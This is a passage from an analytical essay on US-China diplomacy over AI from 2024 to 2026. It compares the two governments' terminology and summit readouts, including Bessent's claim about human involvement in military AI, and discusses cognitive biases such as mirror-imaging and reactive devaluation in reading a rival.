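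China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave a much broader definition in his ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). He described four qualities of the relationship: cooperation as its mainstay, competition within proper limits, manageable differences and lasting peace. The last requires each side to respect the other's political system, core interests and right to development, and to keep to the three joint communiqués issued between 1972 and 1982, which set out the two governments' understandings on Taiwan.

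The two definitions would lead to different complaints. Under the American experts' definition, American use of AI to find Chinese missile submarines, which Ding and Jiang fear, would threaten stability, but American limits on chip sales would not. Under Wang's definition, a Chinese diplomat could also object to the chip limits because they affect China's right to development, although Wang did not mention them.

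The White House did not adopt the American experts' definition either. Its fact sheet based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity" and emphasised trade, as Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*. She thinks Washington wanted to make competition manageable enough to produce economic and political gains, while Beijing wanted to change the vocabulary of the relationship. She calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

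Translation does not explain why Wang used "strategic stability" in a wider sense, because Chinese specialists have long used the Chinese term, *zhanlüe wending* (战略稳定), in the narrower military sense. Ding and Jiang divide it into crisis stability, which weakens when striking first looks attractive, and arms race stability, which weakens when each side feels it must build more. Qi uses the term similarly when he worries that AI could threaten a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

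### "Super intelligence" in September 2026

After Xi's state visit in September 2026, the American readout used "super intelligence" where the Chinese one used "artificial intelligence", *rengong zhineng* (人工智能). According to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson answered reporters' questions about the difference on 26 September, saying that China attached importance to the American position and respected the US choice of term. The spokesperson added that AI was still advancing, and that the parties could talk further and "seek consensus in light of how the process may evolve".

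The answer was polite and committed China to nothing. The spokesperson neither adopted the American term nor objected to it, and the last remark implies that the two governments had not yet agreed on a term. China had little reason to argue, because it could keep using its own term in its own texts.

The translators could have used *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), the Chinese word for superintelligence, but researchers usually keep the term for AI that is far more capable than people in almost every field. If the White House only meant advanced AI, a literal translation would have made the dialogue seem to be about machines that do not yet exist. "Artificial intelligence" is too broad, because it also covers simple software that sorts photographs. An incident channel for "super intelligence" might leave out a fault in a cheap armed drone, which a channel for "artificial intelligence" would presumably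 include.

The abbreviation "SI" can mislead because the Trump administration uses it for super intelligence, while in the Chinese experts' 2024 glossary it stands for swarm intelligence, the ability of many simple units to complete a task together.

### How much of the disagreement is linguistic

Outright mistranslations account for little of the misunderstanding. The worst one in the Chinese glossaries appears in the passage on extremists and weapons. The Chinese text is a warning about what may happen if people fail to manage AI effectively, but the English reads "without insufficient management", which reverses the meaning. Any careful reader would notice the mistake and could correct it by asking one question. "Purposeful" control and "manageable" weapons are harder to spot because they make sense in English, but a bilingual colleague could explain those too.

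Honest conceptual differences take longer to resolve. Li's broad definition of "loss of control" does not appear to serve any Chinese interest, and the American experts gain nothing by keeping misuse separate. Each side has grouped the dangers in a way that makes sense to it. The glossaries are most useful here because officials who know about the difference can list the incidents they want to hear about and avoid the disputed term.

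Both governments also deliberately leave some of their terms vague. Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su observe that the vagueness of "human control" has given states room to explain their different positions. The word "appropriate" gives the Pentagon similar room, and China lets each country choose its own measures for the weapons it considers acceptable. Even a perfect translation would preserve this vagueness. The vagueness has some value, because it let Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear weapons without revealing how their command systems work. But it also lets each government later accuse the other of breaking a promise that the other never thought it had made.

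In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025), a member of the Chinese glossary group, argues that defining AI risk has become a new field of international competition, in which countries and companies promote the accounts of risk that suit them. Dong still prefers to see this as a necessary way of learning about an uncertain technology. Wang's broad definition of "strategic stability" fits the description of competition well, because if the United States accepted it, it would also be accepting a list of Chinese political demands. The dispute over "safety" and "security" is a poor example of such competition, because the ambiguity of *anquan* is much older than the AI rivalry and troubles Chinese engineers too.

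## Mirror-imaging and other errors in reading a rival

Even with an accurate translation, an analyst has to guess why the rival made a statement, usually with little direct evidence. Psychologists and intelligence officers have studied how such guesses go wrong and describe several errors that are easy to confuse with one another.

### Mirror-imaging and three related errors

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival thinks, decides or organises itself as one's own side does. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book based on articles he wrote for the CIA, says analysts fill gaps in their knowledge by assuming that the other side will do what the United States would do in its place. In 1977, for example, American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed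 it, reasoning that South Africa had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful. South Africa later admitted that it had built several nuclear weapons. Heuer accepts that analysts sometimes have nothing better to go on than how their own country would act, but says they should never put much confidence in the resulting judgment.

The similar phrase "mirror image" has a different meaning in social psychology. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph, recalls that the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner visited the Soviet Union and in 1961 used the phrase to describe how closely the Russians' distorted picture of Americans resembled the Americans' picture of Russians. Heuer's analyst wrongly assumes that the rival is like us, whereas Bronfenbrenner's Americans and Russians each assumed that the other side was much worse. The matching Chinese and American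 charges about discourse power fit Bronfenbrenner's description and have little to do with Heuer's error.

People also tend to explain a rival's acts by its character and their own by circumstances. Abbe describes research in which Americans assumed that a speaker believed a position even when told the speaker had been paid to argue for it. This habit usually leads people to judge a rival more harshly. An American official may see the Pentagon's rush to adopt AI as a response to China, but the PLA's purchases as evidence of China's character. A Chinese official can make the same mistake in reverse, seeing the PLA as forced to catch up with a country that is aggressive by nature.

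Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. Someone might welcome a rule that soldiers must be able to switch off a weapon, then start looking for a trick after learning that Beijing proposed it.

The last error is failing to see that one's own defensive steps look threatening to the other side. It is part of the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz described in 1950. As Xiao Qian summarises Herz in her reply to Sisson, no authority stands above states to protect them, and no state can be sure what the others intend. Each therefore arms for its own safety, the others respond, and all end up less secure, even if none of them wants a war.

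Robert Jervis, another political scientist, explained in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) how psychology makes this worse. Leaders who know that they are peaceful tend to assume that the rival knows it too, so they conclude that it is arming to attack rather than out of fear. Jervis later argued that the dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Military AI is hard to classify as defensive or offensive because the same software could help a commander find missile launchers in order to track them or to destroy them, and satellite images cannot show what the software is written to do.

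These errors need different remedies. An American who studies how Beijing makes decisions will do less mirror-imaging but may still overlook how American policy looks to Beijing.

### What the experiments found

In the 1980s Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked American passers-by about a plan for both superpowers to halve their long-range nuclear weapons at once and make further deep cuts over the following years. The researchers attributed the same plan to different sources. When they credited it to President Ronald Reagan, 90 percent of respondents thought it favoured the United States or was even-handed. The figure was 80 percent when they credited it to unnamed strategy experts and 44 percent when they credited it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Compared with the experts, who are the best baseline, Gorbachev's name lowered the figure by 36 percentage points, while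 Reagan's raised it by only 10. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross 1995) treats the effect as a general obstacle to settling disputes.

Gorbachev did propose the plan, in January 1986. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, it surprised the Reagan administration. Officials argued about it for more than a month, and Reagan's reply in February addressed only the first part. That looks like the passers-by's reaction, but officials also had reasons for caution unrelated to who proposed the plan, such as the Soviet advantage in conventional forces in Europe.

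The best evidence on China and the United States comes from parallel survey experiments by Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek, published in World Politics in 2024. The researchers gave respondents in both countries two conflict scenarios, one set in the South China Sea and one in Hawaii. In both countries, people tended to see their own side's actions as defensive and the other side's as offensive. Chinese respondents judged American intentions far more negatively than Americans judged Chinese ones.

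Kertzer, Brutger and Quek asked some respondents to consider the other side's view before answering, a common recommendation for reducing mistrust. This increased support among Americans for answering a conciliatory step with another, but increased support among Chinese respondents for escalating. The researchers concluded that scholars had overstated the benefits of perspective-taking, which can backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are under threat. People who already believe that an opponent is hostile may only imagine that hostility more vividly.

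Other research that Abbe reviews supports this explanation. Students in Zhejiang, China, who took their partner's perspective in a money game sent more money when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. But in a simulated arms race with Canadian participants, pairs in which both negotiators took the other's perspective reached more peaceful outcomes and larger joint gains. They negotiated face to face, so they could learn about each other, while survey respondents can only imagine the other side.

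The Chinese results also show the risk of reasoning from culture. Chinese respondents were less charitable about American motives in these scenarios. One might have expected the opposite, since Abbe reports that East Asians generally pay more attention than Americans to the circumstances behind other people's behaviour.

Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested four other remedies in parallel surveys in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted people to think about economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, or the fact that both sides face the same dilemma. None of the prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. But a short survey prompt is a weak remedy, so these results do not show that years of contact or an inspected agreement would also fail.

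### Why officials may differ

Nearly all these people were members of the public, with no access to intelligence, no colleagues to correct them and no responsibility for the result. Officials have all three, and some have spent decades studying the rival. But Kertzer's review of 162 pairs of experimental results found that political scientists exaggerate how differently elites and the public make decisions. A committee may also be a poor safeguard. Kertzer and colleagues found that groups are as prone as individuals to several biases, including reactive devaluation. In another of their experiments, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed their minds less in response to new information.

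American officials may be harder to reassure than the public. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) reports a December 2022 survey on China's Belt and Road Initiative. The respondents were 1,931 members of the public and 1,270 foreign policy experts, including 255 policymakers from the Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations. On a scale from 0 to 6, the policymakers' sense of threat was 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than that of think tank researchers, academics and the public.

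Lin and Ralston also showed respondents different Chinese assurances. A promise to waive or restructure African debts, which would cost China money, lowered the sense of threat among think tank researchers by half a point. None of the assurances seemed to reassure policymakers. When the Chinese foreign minister asked for fair treatment and complained of double standards, both policymakers and the public felt about 0.23 points more threatened. The effect is small and the survey was about ports and railways, but Chinese statements on AI contain many such appeals, including the demand for equal rights to develop the technology. If the result carries over to AI, appeals that Beijing includes to show it wants only fair treatment could make Americans trust its promises of restraint less.

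The policymakers may know something the others do not, but they may also be overconfident. Lin and Ralston cite Jeffrey Friedman's research, which found that when national security officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true only 58 percent of the time. Expertise can also reduce the sense of threat, since specialists on East Asia felt 0.3 to 0.4 points less threatened than other experts.

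### Assuming the rival is organised like one's own side

Each side can misunderstand how the other's institutions produce restraint statements. The National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy, normally gets the departments to agree before American diplomats announce a position on weapons. The Pentagon may dislike the result, but it has usually had a chance to object. An American who reads a Chinese foreign ministry paper on human control may assume that the PLA went through a similar process and is now committed to the text.

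It is unsafe to assume that a Chinese foreign ministry statement commits the PLA, because the PLA answers to the party's Central Military Commission and the ministry has no authority over it. In January 2011, the PLA flew its new J-20 stealth fighter during a visit by the American defense secretary, Robert Gates, who came away thinking that the flight had surprised China's civilian leaders. But Americans can also make the opposite mistake of treating everything the diplomats say as irrelevant to the armed forces. The defense ministry has publicly repeated the promise of human control. And Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, so a promise he makes himself comes from the PLA's commander, whichever ministry publishes it.

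Chinese analysts may assume too much coordination in Washington. In China, the head of a leading technology company would take a serious risk by publishing an essay on national strategy that contradicted the government. A reader used to that system may see a similar American essay as an authorised message, and a think tank report on the same subject as preparation for it. Some Chinese commentary on the 2026 calls to slow down treated the companies and the politicians who opposed them as parts of one plan.

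The Chinese reading has some basis. American officials move between government, think tanks and companies, and in May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the three leading AI companies "very good partners with the U.S. government", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. But two months earlier the Pentagon had labelled one of the three, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk, which it would have had little reason to do if the government and the companies were coordinating their message. Mirror-imaging is also only one possible explanation for the Chinese reading. A writer at a nationalist newspaper may know that American companies quarrel with their government and still find the simpler story more useful.

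### The Geneva talks of May 2024

On 14 May 2024 the two governments held their first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva. They issued no joint statement and announced no projects. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, compares the two delegations and their accounts of the meeting.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who led | The National Security Council and the State Department | The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
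| Who else came | Senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies | The science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator |
| Main complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions on China's AI sector, including chip controls |
| Purpose of the channel | Discussing AI risk and safety as part of "responsibly managing competition" | Carrying out what Biden and Xi had agreed in San Francisco |
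| Description of the talks | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional, and constructive" |

Neither government appears to have published its view of the other's delegation, so what officials privately concluded is guesswork. Geopolitechs infers that China saw the dialogue mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as earlier climate talks had done, while the United States saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk. If that is right, mirror-imaging would have led each side to assume that the other shared its purpose.

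Each side might have interpreted the other's delegation by the customs of its own capital. An American might have reasoned that Washington would send its China desk to lead technical talks only if it thought the technical content unimportant, and concluded that Beijing did not take AI risk seriously. A Chinese official might have noticed that the White House staff at the talks had also worked on the chip controls. In Beijing, the choice of who leads a delegation is a message, so the official could have concluded that Washington was using safety as a pretext to gather information about a competitor.

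Analysts can learn more by comparing a rival's delegation with that rival's usual practice. According to Geopolitechs, other Chinese agencies usually handle technical negotiations on AI governance, so Beijing's departure from that practice in Geneva is good evidence that it wanted the talks to serve the wider relationship. The choice is weak evidence that China was indifferent to AI risk, because four bodies with technical or regulatory duties also attended, and a government that expected little trust from the other side might reasonably have wanted to repair the relationship first. The American delegation revealed little about whether Washington wanted to prevent accidents or slow China down, because officials responsible for technology and national security would have led the talks in either case.

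The complaints could also have misled both delegations, because each could see its own complaint as grounded in fact and the other's as made in bad faith. Americans who had come to discuss safety could easily have heard the protest about chips as a diversion. The Chinese saw the chip controls as a large part of what was wrong with American AI policy, and may have heard the accusation of misuse as the diversion.

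Geopolitechs does not list the Pentagon, the PLA or China's defence ministry among the participants in the Geneva meeting, so it was a bad place to learn what either country's armed forces would accept. About six months later, Xi and Biden's statement on nuclear weapons showed that Beijing was willing to promise something about military AI, contrary to what participants might have concluded in Geneva.

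### Treating the rival as wholly alien

Analysts who have learned to avoid mirror-imaging can overcorrect. They may decide that Chinese and American officials have values too different for them to share any fears, or that any sign of a shared fear must be faked.

People can overestimate cultural differences. In a study by Shira Mor and colleagues that Abbe describes, American and British students overestimated how strongly Chinese students held collectivist values, which put the group before the individual. Their own values were quite similar to those of the Chinese students. American adults who first thought about what they had in common with a Chinese student guessed more accurately. Heuer would call that projection and advise against relying on it, but here it corrected a stereotype.

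People in China and the United States share at least one fear about AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including these two. The survey described six military uses of AI, which varied in whether the system was involved in killing and how much it did without people. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular in every country. Chinese military specialists express similar unease in their own journals.

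A shared fear does not necessarily lead to restraint. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw greater risks in AI to be less willing to support its military use, but found that they were more willing. One explanation they suggest is that these people saw military AI as a strategic necessity. Someone who fears a technology may not want a rival to be the only one with it.

### When suspicion is justified

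Suspicion of a rival's proposal can be a sound inference. The rival knows its own weapons and plans best, and is unlikely to offer terms that would hurt it. Its enthusiasm for an arms agreement is a good reason to worry if the agreement can only help one side at the other's expense, but not if it would prevent an accident that both fear. The passers-by who marked down Gorbachev's plan may have reasoned that anything good for his side would be bad for theirs, but the experiment cannot show how many had thought about it and how many merely disliked him.

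Suspicion of a rival is sometimes justified. By May 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista examined declassified American documents and concluded that Washington did not want an agreement at the time. Game theorists call this situation Deadlock, in which at least one side prefers no deal even if the other would keep it. It differs from a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both sides would gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. A Soviet diplomat who thought the Americans insincere would have been right, and more empathy would not have saved the talks.

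The arms talks of the 1980s are closer to what Chinese critics suspect about AI. In *Negotiating Primacy*, Cameron (2025) argues that the United States used the concept of strategic stability to tip the nuclear balance in its favour during the negotiations that led to the START I treaty of 1991. In this account, American negotiators wanted to limit Soviet advantages, especially in numbers, while leaving American strengths in high technology unconstrained. Given this precedent, Zhu and Su can reasonably suspect, without any cognitive bias, that rules on responsible conduct might favour American AI in the same way. But the precedent does not show that the drafters of the Political Declaration had that aim, and START I also removed thousands of nuclear warheads from both arsenals.

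Misjudging a rival's motives is harmful in either direction. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) distinguishes a "greedy" state, which wants more than its security requires, from an insecure one. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state by building military advantages and showing resolve. The same policy can frighten an insecure state into arming faster, and its new weapons will then seem to confirm that it is greedy.

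An agency could separate bias from inference by asking experts for their objections to a proposal before telling them who wrote it. Objections raised at that stage are about the text. Elsa Kania's criticism of China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons would pass this test, because a definition that exempts any drone with a recall signal is narrow whoever wrote it. The Chinese complaint that testing rules are easier for countries that already have test ranges would also pass. The charge that a text is a bid for influence usually depends on knowing the author. It may still be correct, but it needs evidence from outside the text.

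Knowing which country issued a statement can help an analyst interpret it, but the analyst should be able to say how. For example, there is reason to be more suspicious of a Chinese text than a Swiss one if the PLA is buying swarms that the text's definition would exempt, but disliking China is not a reason. Chubb (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, found that negative feelings towards China predicted people's estimates of its resolve in a crisis about as strongly as their views of its military and economic power did. Some of that dislike may come from watching China's conduct, but an analyst whose estimate follows general hostility to Beijing is no longer learning from the statements.

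Heuer suggests that analysts ask themselves what would change their minds. Those who cannot think of anything may be too attached to their view to notice evidence against it. The answer is most useful when analysts write it down in advance, because they can make almost any conduct fit a theory afterwards. For example, suppose an American analyst thinks Beijing uses official AI talks only to manage the relationship. Before the next round, the analyst could predict that the foreign ministry's America specialists will lead again and that nobody from the PLA will attend, even if Washington asks for a session on military accidents. If Beijing sends officers who can discuss such accidents in detail, the analyst's suspicion should weaken. An analyst who instead calls their attendance a more elaborate deception, without new evidence of one, is probably showing a bias.

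## One agreement, two accounts: the leaders' statements of 2024 to 2026

The American and Chinese presidents made statements on AI around four meetings between November 2024 and November 2026, and each government gave its own account. In 2024, both accounts included the same promise about nuclear weapons. After the Shenzhen meeting of November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced another promise, that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. Beijing does not appear to have confirmed it.

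Accounts of a meeting can differ because officials write for different readers, or because each government leaves out commitments it may regret so that the record will help it in the next negotiation. The leaders may also never have agreed on the point that one account omits. If the accounts differ only because of their audience, each government should be willing to confirm the missing point when asked. If the leaders never agreed, the point is likely to appear on one side only, in wording that changes, and to lead to no action.

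Chinese readouts make it slightly easier to identify what was agreed, because their drafters separate Xi's statements, the other president's statements and the points both sides accepted. A sentence that begins "Xi stressed" records a Chinese position, even if Trump approved of it.

| Meeting | What both sides have stated | What only one side has stated |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No important difference on this pledge |
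| Beijing, May 2026 | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI | Differences of emphasis |
| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue will meet by or in November, and a channel will carry reports of AI incidents | China: AI must stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | With Russia, that a nuclear war must never be fought (AI is not mentioned) | United States: AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. China: AI should always remain under human control |

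### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the American readout, which Lonergan quotes, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary contained the same pledge. Both governments also said they wanted to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner, wording close to that of China's 2023 Initiative.

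Two governments seldom write matching sentences by accident, so diplomats had almost certainly agreed on the text beforehand. Analysts in both capitals, including Xiao Qian and Qi Haotian, have since treated the pledge as real. Because the 2024 accounts match, they are a useful standard for judging the later ones. They show that Beijing will publish a joint sentence about AI and weapons when it has agreed to one.

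### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to Geopolitechs, China announced after the visit that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The full title of the White House's 17 May fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), promises results for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry". CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* observed that neither side's readout explicitly mentioned the growing competition over technology and digital infrastructure.

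The two accounts differ mostly because they were meant for different audiences. Beijing had treated the 2024 AI talks as support for the whole relationship, so it had good reason to publicize new ones. The White House was addressing people who wanted to sell to China. The agreement to talk was real. American officials acted on it that September, and both governments then put the dialogue in writing.

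The agreement was also small. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), written before Trump arrived, asked whether the leaders could get from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation, and whether later meetings would confirm any progress. By that standard, the summit achieved only the procedural step. The same centre's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) nevertheless credited the meeting with making the treatment of AI more pragmatic.

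US-based commentary was similar. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one contributor found few trade deals relevant to science and technology, but counted new institutions for dealing with mutual vulnerabilities among the summit's "profound yet less eye-catching achievements". Xiao Qian, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), also called the decision significant, and thought it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on AI.

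Chinese scholars did not expect the dialogue to achieve much right away. One Tsinghua specialist quoted in *AI Safety in China* considered a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and preferred narrow topics on which interests overlap. The specialist warned that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and listed communication about AI incidents among the topics worth trying. Washington made a similar proposal a few months later, though there is no evidence that it took the idea from Chinese scholars.

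### Washington, September 2026

On 20 September 2026, four days before Trump and Xi met at the White House, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. Bessent described the purpose as "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two largest AI powers. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

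China accepted within the week. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for SI incidents. Xinhua's list of eight outcomes, published on 26 September, includes both in its seventh item. Xi's remarks from the talks do not mention the incident channel, so an American who read only those remarks might wrongly think that China had ignored it.

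The two texts use different terms for the technology and differ in one preposition. The next exchange will occur "by November 2026" in the American version, which would have allowed an October meeting, and "in November 2026" in the Chinese version. Neither government seems to have drawn attention to the difference, which looks more like loose drafting than a dispute.

In Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), the Chinese readout of the talks on 24 September, Xi says that the two countries can continue their dialogue, exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and prevent people from misusing it. He then says that humanity must keep control of the technology, or, in the official English version that Lonergan quotes, that "AI must be kept under human control". Xi was speaking for himself there, and the sentence is absent from China's own list of what the two sides agreed, so Beijing did not claim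 in September that Trump had promised to keep AI under human control.

Lonergan reads the 2026 sentence as an echo of the 2024 pledge. The sentence covers far more than the pledge, since it applies to all AI, but it commits a government to less. Unlike the pledge, which specifies a decision that a person must make, it mentions no decision, weapon or official, and it would be hard to say what a government had to do to break it.

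Only the Chinese readout mentions keeping AI under control, probably because of the two sides' bargaining aims. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A White House statement about keeping AI under control might have sounded like a concession on that leadership. In the Chinese readout, Trump sounds more agreeable and says that AI concerns humanity's future and that the two countries should keep talking about it. He may well have made both statements. Xi had his own aim, as he also said that the two countries should play to their strengths "instead of guarding against each other" (而不是相互设防). A Chinese reader would take that as a complaint about American technology controls, which Bessent had excluded from the talks in Manhattan.

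### What the two governments published after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). He does not mention armed forces or weapons in connection with AI.

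The wording is slightly firmer than in September, when the Chinese text used *guankong* (管控), which means managing as well as controlling. Xi used the same word in Shenzhen for how the two countries should handle their disagreements, but for AI he now used *kongzhi* (控制), the ordinary word for control, and added "ensure" and "always". The sentence is almost identical to a request in the 2023 Initiative, though, so he was returning to China's standard language rather than offering Trump something new.

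Trump also raises AI in the Chinese readout, where he proposes more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" (超级智能), a list that sounds more like business than arms control. Xinhua's English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), omits this proposal but keeps Trump's statement that the United States does not support Taiwan independence. An American who relied on the English text would think that only Xi had raised AI.

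In both versions, the only new thing the two sides "agreed" to do was draw up an action plan for the relationship. Neither version says the plan will cover AI.

The White House does not seem to have published its own readout, but it did post the declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued the same day. The White House's version, *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), puts the United States first and calls Xi "State Chairman", while Xinhua's version, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), puts China first and calls him "President". The declaration's four points concern UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war. The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks.

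The leaders did not use the declaration to repeat the 2024 pledge on AI and bring Russia into it, although it was an obvious place to do so and Stokes, Scharre and Wallin had in effect proposed this a year earlier. Russia may have objected, or nobody may have suggested it. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, called the declaration symbolic and noted that it contained no arms control commitments.

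### What Bessent said the leaders had agreed

The claim about military AI comes from an interview that Bessent gave to CNBC on 20 November, the day after the meeting. He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne carries the Reuters report with his words, and he described the agreement in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
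- "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are three different promises. If an automatic gun on a warship shoots down an incoming missile before any sailor can react, that breaks a rule about "any military decisions", but few people would call it a major military action. If a general approves an attack by a thousand drones that then choose their own targets, the attack satisfies Bessent's last version because a human was involved in launching it. Whether it satisfies the second version depends on whether "autonomous" describes the whole attack or what the drones do once they are in the air. It breaks the first version if each choice of target counts as a military decision.

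The narrower versions are a better guide to what Washington would accept. Bessent said "major" twice, and the Pentagon had announced a new command for autonomous warfare seven weeks earlier. A government with those plans is unlikely to have promised to involve a person in every military decision. Headlines varied. AsiaOne's refers to "military AI decisions" in general, while Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, also used a headline about AI launching "major military strikes" and added that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

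"Involved" is also a weak word, since it does not say how much the person must know or decide.

In the interview, Bessent introduced his last version with "when it says that both sides agree", which suggests he may have had a document in mind. But people also say "it says" loosely when they speak without notes, and if an agreed text exists, neither government appears to have released it.

### Whether Beijing confirmed it

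As far as the public record shows, Beijing has not confirmed any of the three versions of Bessent's claim. Its readout supports a broader, vaguer claim, that Xi wants all AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account, since it would cover weapons that use AI. But Beijing presents it as Xi's position and does not say that Trump agreed.

Neither Chinese ministry appears to have given a later answer either. The foreign ministry's last known comment on American AI policy before the meeting came on 16 November, when a reporter asked about an agreement on AI supply chains that Washington had signed with nine countries. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed "small circles", according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). The defence ministry held its monthly press conference on 26 November, six days after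 Bessent's interview. A state news site that reposted the transcript, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), tagged it with Taiwan independence, a border region disputed with India and an amphibious assault ship, but not with AI. The tags may not cover everything that was said, but an announcement about AI weapons would probably have been tagged.

Xinhua's *Trump calls trilateral summit with Xi, Putin one of most momentous* (2026) covers Trump's press conference of 20 November. In it, he praises the declaration with Xi and Putin and says that the three countries agreed that nuclear conflict must never happen. The report does not mention AI, though Xinhua may have omitted any remarks he made about it.

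Differences in audience are a poor explanation for the Shenzhen mismatch. Xi's general sentence suits Chinese readers and the developing countries that Beijing wants to lead, but general language suited them in 2024 too, and China still published the pledge on nuclear weapons alongside its general hopes for AI. Chinese officials have also promised human control over weapons many times at the UN. They had no domestic reason to hide a promise that Xi had already made to another American president in firmer terms.

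Bargaining is a more plausible explanation. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Beijing may have been unwilling to give Washington a joint success on military AI in the same week. When Bessent announced the agreement in an interview, he also said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, reports that analysts saw the new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal as threats to the détente.

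Bessent had a motive to present whatever the leaders said as favourably as possible. On 10 November he had told an audience in New York that the United States expected to exchange practices with China on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Renshaw and Hunnicutt judged that the Asian trip produced few tangible victories. If Trump and Xi had only each spoken in favour of human control, Bessent could have described that in good faith as an agreement and added the military part himself.

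The leaders probably shared a general opinion but did not agree on a text about military AI. Only the American side has reported the promise, its wording changed within a single interview, and neither government has said how it would carry the promise out. There may still have been a private understanding that Beijing chose not to publish, which is easier to believe because the promise would commit China to little beyond what it already says. Beijing's silence is weak evidence for either view, because Chinese officials had no pressing reason to contradict Bessent over a claim that made both presidents look responsible, especially a few weeks before Trump and Xi were due to meet again.

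### The dialogue due in November

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November as promised. In his New York speech, Bessent said the two governments had started on a new round of AI talks and were setting up the direct channel for incidents, according to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The report's Chinese phrase for "started on", 已开始着手, could mean that the talks had begun or only that officials had begun work on them.

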